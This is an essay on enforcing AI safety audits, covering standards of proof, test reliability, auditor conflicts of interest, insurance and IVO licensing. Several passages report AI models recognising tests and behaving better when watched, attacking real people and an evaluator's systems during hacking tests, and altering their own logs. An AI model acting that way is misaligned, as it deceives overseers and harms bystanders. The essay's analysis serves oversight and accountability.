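Fair criteria for excluding or fining a developer are of little use if the auditor cannot show that the developer broke them. How much evidence the auditor needs depends on the action it wants to take. One suspicious test result may justify asking a developer to look again, but usually not a fine. Emergency stops need separate treatment, because a brief stop may be worth ordering on fairly weak evidence if the danger is serious and immediate.

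### Why punishment needs more proof than advice

Suppose an auditor is 50 per cent sure that a new model helps users write malicious software, which the developer had promised to prevent. If the auditor is wrong, advising another week of tests would waste a week of a few engineers' time. Withdrawing the developer's certificate would do more harm, because customers would leave a company that did nothing wrong and fewer people would believe the auditor when it next found a real fault.

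Let *C* be the cost of sanctioning an innocent developer and *M* the cost of sparing a guilty one. On average, a sanction does more good than harm if the probability of a breach is above

*C* / (*C* + *M*).

If wrongly withdrawing a certificate is nine times as bad as wrongly leaving it in place, the auditor should be at least 90 per cent sure before withdrawing it. For advice, the ratio might be reversed, and being 10 per cent sure would be enough.

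American courts use three main standards of proof. Most civil cases require only that a claim is more likely true than not. Some more serious civil matters, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital, require "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A severe sanction does not always require a higher standard. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court accepted the ordinary civil standard even though the Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred a man from working with investment advisers. A legislature could therefore probably let an AI regulator impose heavy sanctions on the same standard. A higher standard would be wiser, at least while the evidence comes mainly from AI tests with unknown error rates.

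### How often a flagged release is in breach

Suppose 5 per cent of model releases breach a safety rule. A test catches 80 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other releases. Many people would guess that a flagged release is very likely to be in breach, but the true figure is about 46 per cent. The numbers are easiest to follow for 8,000 releases:

| | In breach | Not in breach | Share in breach |
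|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 400 | 7,600 | 5% |
| Flagged by one test | 320 | 380 | 46% |
| Flagged by a second, independent test as well | 256 | 19 | 93% |

The test flags 80 per cent of releases with a breach and 5 per cent of those without one. It is therefore wrong less often about releases without a breach, but there are 19 times as many of them. Each flag multiplies the odds of a breach by 16, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 16:19 after one flag and to 256:19 after two.

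After one flag, the developer is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, so the result would not meet even the ordinary civil standard of proof. Two flags could support a serious sanction. But if the auditor imposes sanctions only when both tests flag a release, 144 of the 400 breaches go unsanctioned, compared with 80 under a single test. The auditor should still advise developers whose releases fail only one test.

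The chance that a flagged release is in breach depends heavily on the starting figure of 5 per cent. If only 1 per cent of releases were in breach, one flag would mean a 14 per cent chance of a breach. If a credible whistleblower had already raised the chance to 30 per cent, one flag would raise it to 87 per cent. Frontier developers release too few models for anyone to estimate the true rate well.

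The auditor also needs to know how often its own test is wrong. To reduce false alarms, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeatedly revised a program that looks for cheating by AI models. It then estimated how many cases the program missed by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. AISI still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. An auditor that wants to sanction a developer should publish at least this much about its methods.

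### Why two tests can make the same mistake

The 93 per cent figure assumes that the tests make their errors independently. Suppose that half of the 380 innocent releases flagged by the first test have some quirk that always sets off the second test too. The second test would then wrongly confirm about 200 of them instead of 19, and only 56 per cent of the releases that failed both tests would be in breach.

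Shared errors are quite likely in AI testing because two auditors may use the same public test questions, the same AI model to grade the answers, or the same faulty software. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could solve it, and the model it was testing tried to break into AISI's testing systems. A second auditor that copied the faulty setup might have confirmed the result without learning anything about how the model handles a solvable task.

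Models can also misread different tests in the same way. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other. If a model misunderstands the purpose of two tests, both could therefore flag it even though it behaves well in practice. The research comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in people discounting bad test results, but an outside auditor could repeat the experiment.

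A second test adds more if it works differently from the first. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people search for faults, and explains the limits of each. One fixed test plus records from real use would usually be better evidence than two similar fixed tests.

### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work. This figure is for one model in one test, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as usual.

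In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of its automated audit transcripts. But cheema found little or no information about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a task that tempted models to cheat. When the task included a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's barely changed. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

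An auditor cannot rely on models to disclose that they have recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Test awareness mostly weakens good results as evidence, since a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well. Bad results are harder to dismiss. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to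 believe it is in a simulation.

This seems right for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but punishing its developer requires more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The result therefore doesn't show that Anthropic released an unsafe product.

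Records of staff actions largely avoid this problem. If the auditor picked its 500 alarms at random and found 140 late, the true share of late alarms is very probably between 24 and 32 per cent, far above a 5 per cent limit, whatever the model suspects. But the company has to protect such records from its own models. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own logs, according to 凤凰网.

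### Standards and access

AI auditors lack settled standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that standardised tools and measures are in short supply, and that developers often leave documentation incomplete because they regard it as slow and optional. A developer facing a fine could argue that another auditor would have passed it, and without good records neither side could prove what happened.

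Auditors' access is often too narrow to support a case that a developer will contest. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers conducted the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. In a hearing over a large fine, OpenAI could challenge every conclusion that depended on something the researchers could not check.

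An auditor must also be able to repeat its test if the developer appeals. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. In one exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran the models itself. The study found that evaluators who designed tests but didn't control the computing power, funding and model access the tests required had partial independence at most. A developer could defeat such an auditor's case by refusing to let it run the test again.

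### Which assurance level could support which sanction

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence in an audit, called AI Assurance Levels. They do not link the levels to sanctions, so the matches in the last column below are only suggestions.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can still miss | Sanction it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Advice, a qualified opinion or a referral |
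| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, internal documents and interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Adverse publication or a withdrawn certificate |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | A large fine or a long suspension |
| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, several separate teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | The same sanctions, even against a developer that tries hard to deceive |

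Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought level 3 audits might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Auditors could not yet support any heavy sanction if every one required a level 3 audit.

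But a single breach is often much easier to prove than the safety of a whole company. An auditor doing a level 1 audit might find a signed message from a manager telling staff to ignore the alarms. If genuine, the message could support a fine, even though the auditor has seen little else of the company. The table is therefore most useful for broad judgments, such as whether a developer's monitoring is adequate.

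Goyal and colleagues offer a way to work out what an auditor needs for a particular accusation. They train a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit task, and measure its accuracy as they vary its access to the model, its number of queries and its size. They then draw curves through the combinations that give the same accuracy. If a curve runs from little access and many queries to a lot of access and few queries, an auditor can substitute more queries for access, or the reverse.

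They tried this on three tasks:

- To estimate whether a model treats two groups differently, the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access to the model's internals.
- To detect a developer that reports a model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent, access to the internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, access to the first internal layer was crucial, while more queries and a larger probe helped modestly.

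More access did not always help detect kinds of lies that were absent from the probe's training data. The first two tasks used small models trained by the researchers, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. Still, a developer that wants to protect its trade secrets could reasonably offer an auditor testing for discrimination more queries instead of deeper access, but the same offer would not help an auditor who suspects that the developer is faking its answers.

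### Notice, reply and appeal

Procedure should also become stricter as the sanction becomes more severe. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court said that the procedure a government owes someone depends on what that person could lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce mistakes, and what those safeguards would cost the public. The rule binds governments, but a private auditor could use the same reasoning to set its procedures:

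| Sanction | Proof | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | A reasonable suspicion | Nothing formal | The developer may disagree |
| Adverse publication | More likely than not | A draft, and two weeks to correct errors | The developer's reply appears with the report |
| Withdrawn certificate | Clear and convincing | Written charges, the evidence, and time to reply and fix the fault | An appeal to people who did not make the decision |
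| Fine or long suspension | Clear and convincing, with results that others can repeat | A full hearing before a neutral judge | An appeal to a court, with any fine unpaid until it ends |
| Emergency stop | Credible evidence of a grave and near danger | Notice, if there is time | A hearing within days, and automatic expiry |

A notice should name the rule, the release and the evidence, because a developer cannot answer a charge as vague as "the model is unsafe". The developer's answer may change the case, as Anthropic's point about the missing safeguards does. But a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model to pass them, so the auditor could instead show them to an independent expert whom the developer chooses and who promises to keep them secret.

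More procedure is not always better. If the model stays on sale during an appeal that takes a year, the developer may appeal a correct decision just to gain time. Fixed deadlines for both sides would help, and an appeals panel could let a sanction take effect before the appeal is decided if the developer's case looks hopeless.

### Graduated enforcement and emergency stops

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the broad base with persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to warnings, civil fines, criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end near the base, partly because companies know that harsher penalties can follow.

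Ayres and Braithwaite argued that punishing first wastes money and makes willing companies defensive, while relying only on persuasion lets unwilling ones take advantage. An auditor might start by recommending that the developer with the late alarms add reviewers. If the next sample is as bad, the auditor could publish the finding, and after a third bad sample it could ask the government for a fine. Each step also adds evidence, so by the third sample the developer can hardly claim that it had one bad month or didn't understand the rule.

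One objection to the pyramid is that a catastrophe may leave no time for a second step. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents peaked over three days, and OpenAI did not trace it to them until a week later. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions an earlier attack by OpenAI agents, on the software service RubyGems in May, that independent researchers discovered only later. A warning letter with a month to reply would have been useless in either case. Braithwaite later stressed that starting at the base is a presumption, which a regulator may override for good reason. This only partly answers the objection, because a regulator that follows the pyramid learns whom to trust from repeated dealings, and a catastrophe might happen during the first.

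The decision to stop a model should be separate from the decision to punish its developer. Suppose a two-week stop would cost $50 million and might prevent a disaster that would cost $10 billion. The stop is worth ordering if it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the disaster. A single flag from the test described earlier, with its 46 per cent chance of a breach, is too weak to justify a fine. It could justify a stop, but only if a breach carries at least a 1.1 per cent chance of a disaster that the stop would prevent. Most breaches, including most late paperwork, would carry a far smaller chance.

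This reasoning could also make almost any model look dangerous enough to stop. If the imagined disaster would cost $1 trillion, a chance of 1 in 20,000 is enough to justify an order. An emergency order should therefore be short and come from an accountable official, and each extension should require new evidence or a fuller hearing. Nobody should treat the order as proof that the developer did wrong.

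Similarly, the Supreme Court held in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer based on his horse's positive drug test before giving him a full hearing, but that he was entitled to a prompt one afterwards. The state's law failed because it did not guarantee that prompt hearing.

Deciding when to lift a stop may be harder than ordering one. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they suspected they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A good result on a repeated test is therefore weak evidence that a developer has fixed a model. The official should also ask what the developer changed, and could allow limited use under close monitoring before lifting the stop completely.

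## Who pays the auditor and who can punish it

An auditor may leave good evidence against a developer out of its report, especially if the developer pays the auditor. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. A large experiment in India found that auditors reported far more honestly when someone other than the audited company chose them, paid them and checked their work. Another option is to rely on insurers, which lose their own money after an accident, though insurance does not always make the companies they insure more careful.

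### Why a paying client can expect leniency

Suppose the auditor that found the 140 late alarms makes a profit of $200,000 a year from the developer and hopes to keep it as a client for eight more years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, the report would cost the auditor $800,000 in expected profit. The auditor could avoid this loss without lying, by sampling alarms from a quieter month or describing the delays as isolated.

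In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that this conflict of interest is a serious flaw in the proposals for IVOs. Supporters of the proposals put more trust in competition between IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that "the builder, tester, and standard-setter are three separate entities".

New York's car emissions testing has the same separation. The state sets the limits, private garages do the tests, and drivers choose the garage. The price is fixed, so garages cannot compete on it, but a driver whose car passes may come back for repairs worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, the pass rate rose by about 0.09 percentage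 points for each extra facility within 0.2 miles. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each extra competitor turned slightly more than one in every hundred failures into a pass.

The study was observational, and garages close together might differ in other ways. But two further results suggest cheating. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a university's or a police department's, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. The effect appeared only in cars built before 2001, whose test results were easier to manipulate. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

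Stricter limits may not help if inspectors can get around them. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. It seems unlikely that so many owners had repaired their cars in time.

Few people care whether a stranger's car really passed its emissions test, but insurers and large customers may want an accurate report on an AI developer. If they rejected reports from lenient auditors, competition among auditors could reward accuracy. However, there are very few frontier developers, so losing one client would hurt an auditor much more than losing one driver hurts a garage.

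### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures emissions in three seasons and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board. An auditing firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

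Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of these for the new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
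- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

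The remaining factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, engineers made unannounced visits to some of these factories too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the factories in the new one. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the auditors' incentives rather than from better auditors.

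The factories in the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other factories. This drop was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest factories. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit. Better audits might have achieved little if the board had never punished anyone.

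Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when somebody checks their readings. If nobody checks, a factory can secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. An auditor paid too little to cover the cost of the measurements will be tempted to skip them. Some evidence, though not from random assignment, suggests that the accuracy payments helped on their own in the second year.

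A frontier developer's safety practices are harder to measure than a chimney's emissions. A second auditor could recount how many alarms came late, but might reasonably disagree about whether the developer's monitoring was adequate overall. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing about such judgments, they would learn to guess what the second auditor was likely to write. Payments for accuracy should therefore cover only findings that someone else can check.

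### Assignment, pooled fees, fixed terms and repeat audits

A regulator could assign AI auditors by lottery from those with the right skills. This would protect developers from an official who wanted to send a hostile auditor to a company that had quarrelled with the government. A developer should also be able to reject an auditor for a narrow reason, such as close ties to a rival. But if only three auditors could assess a frontier developer, each would expect to audit the same companies again. A developer might also still reward leniency, for example by offering jobs to the auditor's staff.

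If fees are pooled, developers no longer pay their auditors directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. The law should set companies' contributions in advance, because developers that could cut them after critical audits could still pressure the auditors. The fund would also accept charitable donations, which could create a different problem, since critics already attack some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, as Curi reported.

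An auditor may also want access from a developer, as well as money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it needs OpenAI's agreement to return after its six-week pilot. A legal right of access would protect an unpaid evaluator better than a larger budget would.

A fixed term stops the developer from dismissing an auditor after an unfavorable report. The auditor might serve five years, removable only for misconduct, and then leave for good. But a term limit achieves little on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but an auditor known for leniency could find work at another factory. When Congress reformed financial auditing in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation has a further drawback in AI, because a new team may need months to understand a developer's systems.

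Repeat audits make it riskier for an auditor to hide a fault. Let *G* be what an auditor gains from a lenient report, *q* the chance that somebody repeats the audit, *d* the chance that the second audit exposes the fault, and *L* what the first auditor then loses. Leniency does not pay if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *G*.

In the example of the late alarms, *G* was $800,000. If a regulator repeats one audit in five and exposes hidden faults 80 per cent of the time, the auditor has a 16 per cent chance of getting caught, so the loss from getting caught must be more than $5 million, which is what the auditor earns from one client in 25 years. A fine equal to one year's fee would be much too small, but an auditor with several clients could easily lose more than $5 million if it lost its licence.

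The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier one. It does not require random repeat audits, or require that a different IVO carry them out. Both would be sensible additions, given the results in Gujarat.

Bans on financial ties are more common in AI law. The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit has the same bans on financial interests and result-based fees as the Illinois audit. The Under Secretary would write separate conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, which would have to disclose their sources of funding. Such bans prevent the crudest conflicts, such as an auditor owning shares in its client. But an auditor that annoys a client can still lose the $800,000 in future audit fees, because the bans don't cover ordinary fees.

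### The case for making insurers the judges

Weil would replace developer-chosen auditors with compulsory liability insurance. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. Their expected costs are $1 million and $10 million a year. An insurer that mistakes the careless developer for a safe one and charges it $2 million a year loses $8 million a year on average. An auditor that makes the same mistake keeps its fee and may face no consequences.

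The insurer would therefore have a reason to inspect the developer closely, even though the developer chooses and pays it. The insurer could also sanction the developer by charging more, refusing to renew the policy, or covering it only if it fixed its monitoring. If the law required insurance for every frontier model, a developer that no insurer would cover would have to stop.

Compulsory insurance also helps when a developer is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause. A start-up with $500 million in assets can lose at most $500 million, even if its model causes $10 billion in damage, so it has little financial reason to worry about the other $9.5 billion. If the start-up has to buy $10 billion of cover, the premium will reflect much more of that risk.

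Fire insurance is one encouraging precedent. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Benjamin Franklin founded America's first mutual fire insurer, owned by its policyholders, in Philadelphia in 1752. The insurer encouraged people to build in brick, spread methods of fire prevention and helped improve firefighters' equipment.

### When insurance fails to regulate

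Insurance can also create moral hazard, where customers are less careful because someone else will pay for an accident. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information that might help someone sue them. Competition can thus tempt insurers to be lenient, as Bennett and colleagues found with garages.

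For frontier AI, Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine losses. Ideally, one specialised mutual insurer would cover the few major developers. The law would also bar a developer from using a "pure captive", an insurer it owns, because the developer would then be judging its own risks. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

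In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) also favours a mutual, which would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared research. Every member would lose money if another had an accident, so each would have a reason to take the reviews seriously. But the members would also be competitors, and a large developer might use its influence to raise a smaller one's premiums. The mutual would therefore need independent staff to make decisions about individual members.

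An insurer has little reason to prevent harm that its customer doesn't have to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group on frontier AI, writing that insurance probably won't work without liability. If courts could not hold a developer liable when criminals used its model to attack a hospital, the insurer would owe nothing and could ignore that risk. A law that required insurance but shielded developers from lawsuits would defeat much of its own purpose.

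Insurers also need data. In the early years of cyber insurance, companies kept most cyberattacks secret, according to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI. Insurers could not tell how often attacks happened or what they cost, so they mostly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. Attackers also kept changing their methods. AI insurers would face both problems, and they would have no past claims to draw on for a catastrophe that has never happened. Mandatory incident reports and detailed accounts of near misses like the break-in at Hugging Face would help.

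The size of the possible losses is a harder problem. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $1 billion one. The government could cover losses above a ceiling, but the insurer would still have no financial stake in them. One fault in a widely used model could also harm thousands of customers on the same day, whereas house fires in different cities mostly happen independently. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are already pulling back from AI, and proposes four government measures to help an AI insurance market develop.

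Insurance is therefore probably most useful for serious but survivable accidents, where a developer or its insurer can pay the victims. For the largest dangers, somebody has to be able to stop a model before it causes harm. A government could still use insurers' inspections as evidence, since an insurer's refusal to cover a model at any price is a fairly clear warning.

### How an IVO could lose its licence

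An auditor that does not risk its own capital needs another reason to fear a bad audit. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan for assessing models was materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that impairs its work, or if it loses its independence from the AI industry. An IVO can also lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, or if models it verified prove to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk.

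An IVO can defend itself against the last charge by showing that it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make them, not from any weakness in the IVO's own work. Suppose the IVO had recommended an automatic pause when alarms went unreviewed, the developer refused, and the developer's agents later escaped. The IVO would keep its licence if the pause would have solved the problem. If it had recommended only two more reviewers, who could not have kept up, the defence would fail.

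This defence gives an IVO a strong reason to put unwelcome findings in writing, because it might later lose its whole business over a lenient report. A nervous IVO might also recommend 200 corrections so it could claim to have warned of anything that went wrong. The Under Secretary could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations and explain which are essential.

Revoking an IVO's licence may be too severe a penalty for officials to use often. Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in the Enron case. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then most of the firm's staff and clients had left. If only three IVOs had licences, an official might also hesitate to revoke one IVO's licence because the other two might not have room for its clients.

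An IVO that knowingly misrepresents something important breaks the law and can lose its licence, but the section of the bill on IVOs sets fines only for developers. For a moderately bad audit, a fine or a temporary ban on new clients would be easier to use than revoking the IVO's licence.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

People harmed by a product might also sue the auditor that approved it. The best-known recent example involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. PIP secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body hired by PIP, certified the company's quality system for more than a decade. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a French court later sent PIP's founder to prison. PIP had gone bankrupt,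 so many women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance, and had never examined the implants or PIP's business records. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the law at the time did not generally require a notified body to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect a manufacturer's business records. But a notified body that had evidence of a possible fault had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left it to national law to decide when a careless notified body must compensate patients. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later.

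French courts were more willing to find TÜV Rheinland liable. In 2017 a commercial court in Toulon ordered it to provisionally pay about 20,000 women €3,000 each. In a separate case in 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent. One argument against it was that PIP's purchase records would have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

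The case shows how much an audit's effectiveness depends on what the law requires the auditor to check. The EU now requires notified bodies to visit the makers of such implants unannounced at least once every five years. An AI law could similarly require auditors to compare a developer's claims with records that are hard to fake. For example, if a developer said five employees reviewed every alarm, the auditor could check their working hours against the number of alarms.

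American victims would have a much weaker case under the FRONTIER Act. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A company that lost $2 billion in property, for example, could not sue the IVO. To prove wilful misconduct, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO had intentionally acted for a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious and very large risk. An IVO that followed the Act and its rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

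Some protection may be reasonable, because a single lawsuit over a major disaster could bankrupt any auditor, and few competent organisations might take the work without a limit on liability. But the bill protects even a very careless IVO. Congress could instead let victims sue for negligence and cap the damages at, say, ten times the yearly fee.

A cap would also weaken lawsuits as a deterrent to leniency. If the fee is $1 million, the auditor could lose at most $10 million, so leniency that gained it $800,000 would still be profitable on average unless its chance of losing a lawsuit was above 8 per cent. Disasters are probably too rare to make the chance that high. Liability can help compensate victims, but random repeat audits are likely to affect auditors' everyday behaviour more, because they can expose a bad audit before anyone gets hurt.

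### Should auditors earn a bounty for finding faults?

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to argue that if auditors have a reason to overlook faults, having the government pay them for each fault they find would not solve the problem. In the model, unsafe companies develop AI faster but risk a disaster, and they have to slow down if caught. Private regulators, which do the work of auditors, can be careful or careless. A careful one has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company, but being careful costs one unit more. A careless one catches nobody.

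Companies in the model can see how careful their auditor is before they decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only if their auditor is careful. Over time, auditors and companies copy their most successful peers.

The government can pay 1.2 units in one of two ways. Under a bounty, the auditor gets the money only if it catches an unsafe company. Under vigilant pay, every auditor gets the money but loses it if the government finds that it missed an unsafe company. The auditors then earn the following:

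| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant pay, careful auditor | Vigilant pay, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only under a careful auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When auditors are paid a bounty for each violation they report, careless auditors always earn more than careful ones. A careful auditor deters companies from misbehaving, so it finds nothing to report and cannot recover the cost of being careful. Auditors therefore stop investing in better tests, and companies become unsafe again.

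Vigilant pay makes carefulness profitable in the last row, where companies respond to the quality of their auditor. In general, the payment has to be larger than

(extra cost of being careful) / (1 − *p*²),

where *p* is a careless auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. With *p* at zero, any payment above one unit is enough. In the simulations, many auditors became careful where society would benefit from safer companies, and unsafe behaviour fell. It did not disappear, because auditors can become complacent once companies are always safe, as the second row suggests. Very generous payments also led auditors to slow down companies whose work carried little risk.

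Bova and colleagues also compared this system with a government that inspected every company itself with equal skill. The government prevented more unsafe behaviour but held back many more harmless projects, so vigilant pay is more attractive when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is.

Companies do not choose their auditors in the model, so it leaves out the problem Weil began with. It also assumes that the government can discover what an auditor missed, and for frontier AI this would require skilled staff and repeat audits. Still, its main result fits the Gujarat experiment, which paid auditors for accuracy rather than for the number of violations they reported. The FRONTIER Act's revocation rule also works somewhat like vigilant pay, since an IVO keeps its licence and the resulting income unless it misses a serious fault.

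### Telling careful auditors from careless ones

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, added the public to a similar model. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. The regulators may be private auditors, and they earn money only when people use the system. Compared with cutting corners, enforcing the rules changes a regulator's earnings by

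−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*,

where *c* is the cost of enforcement, *x* is the share of users who trust AI, *y* is the share of developers that are safe, and *v* is the cost of punishing an unsafe developer. This is always negative, so regulators learn to cut corners. The size of the penalty on developers does not appear in the formula, so harsher penalties cannot solve the problem by themselves.

A reward *R* for each unsafe developer caught changes the formula to

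−*c* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*R* − *v*).

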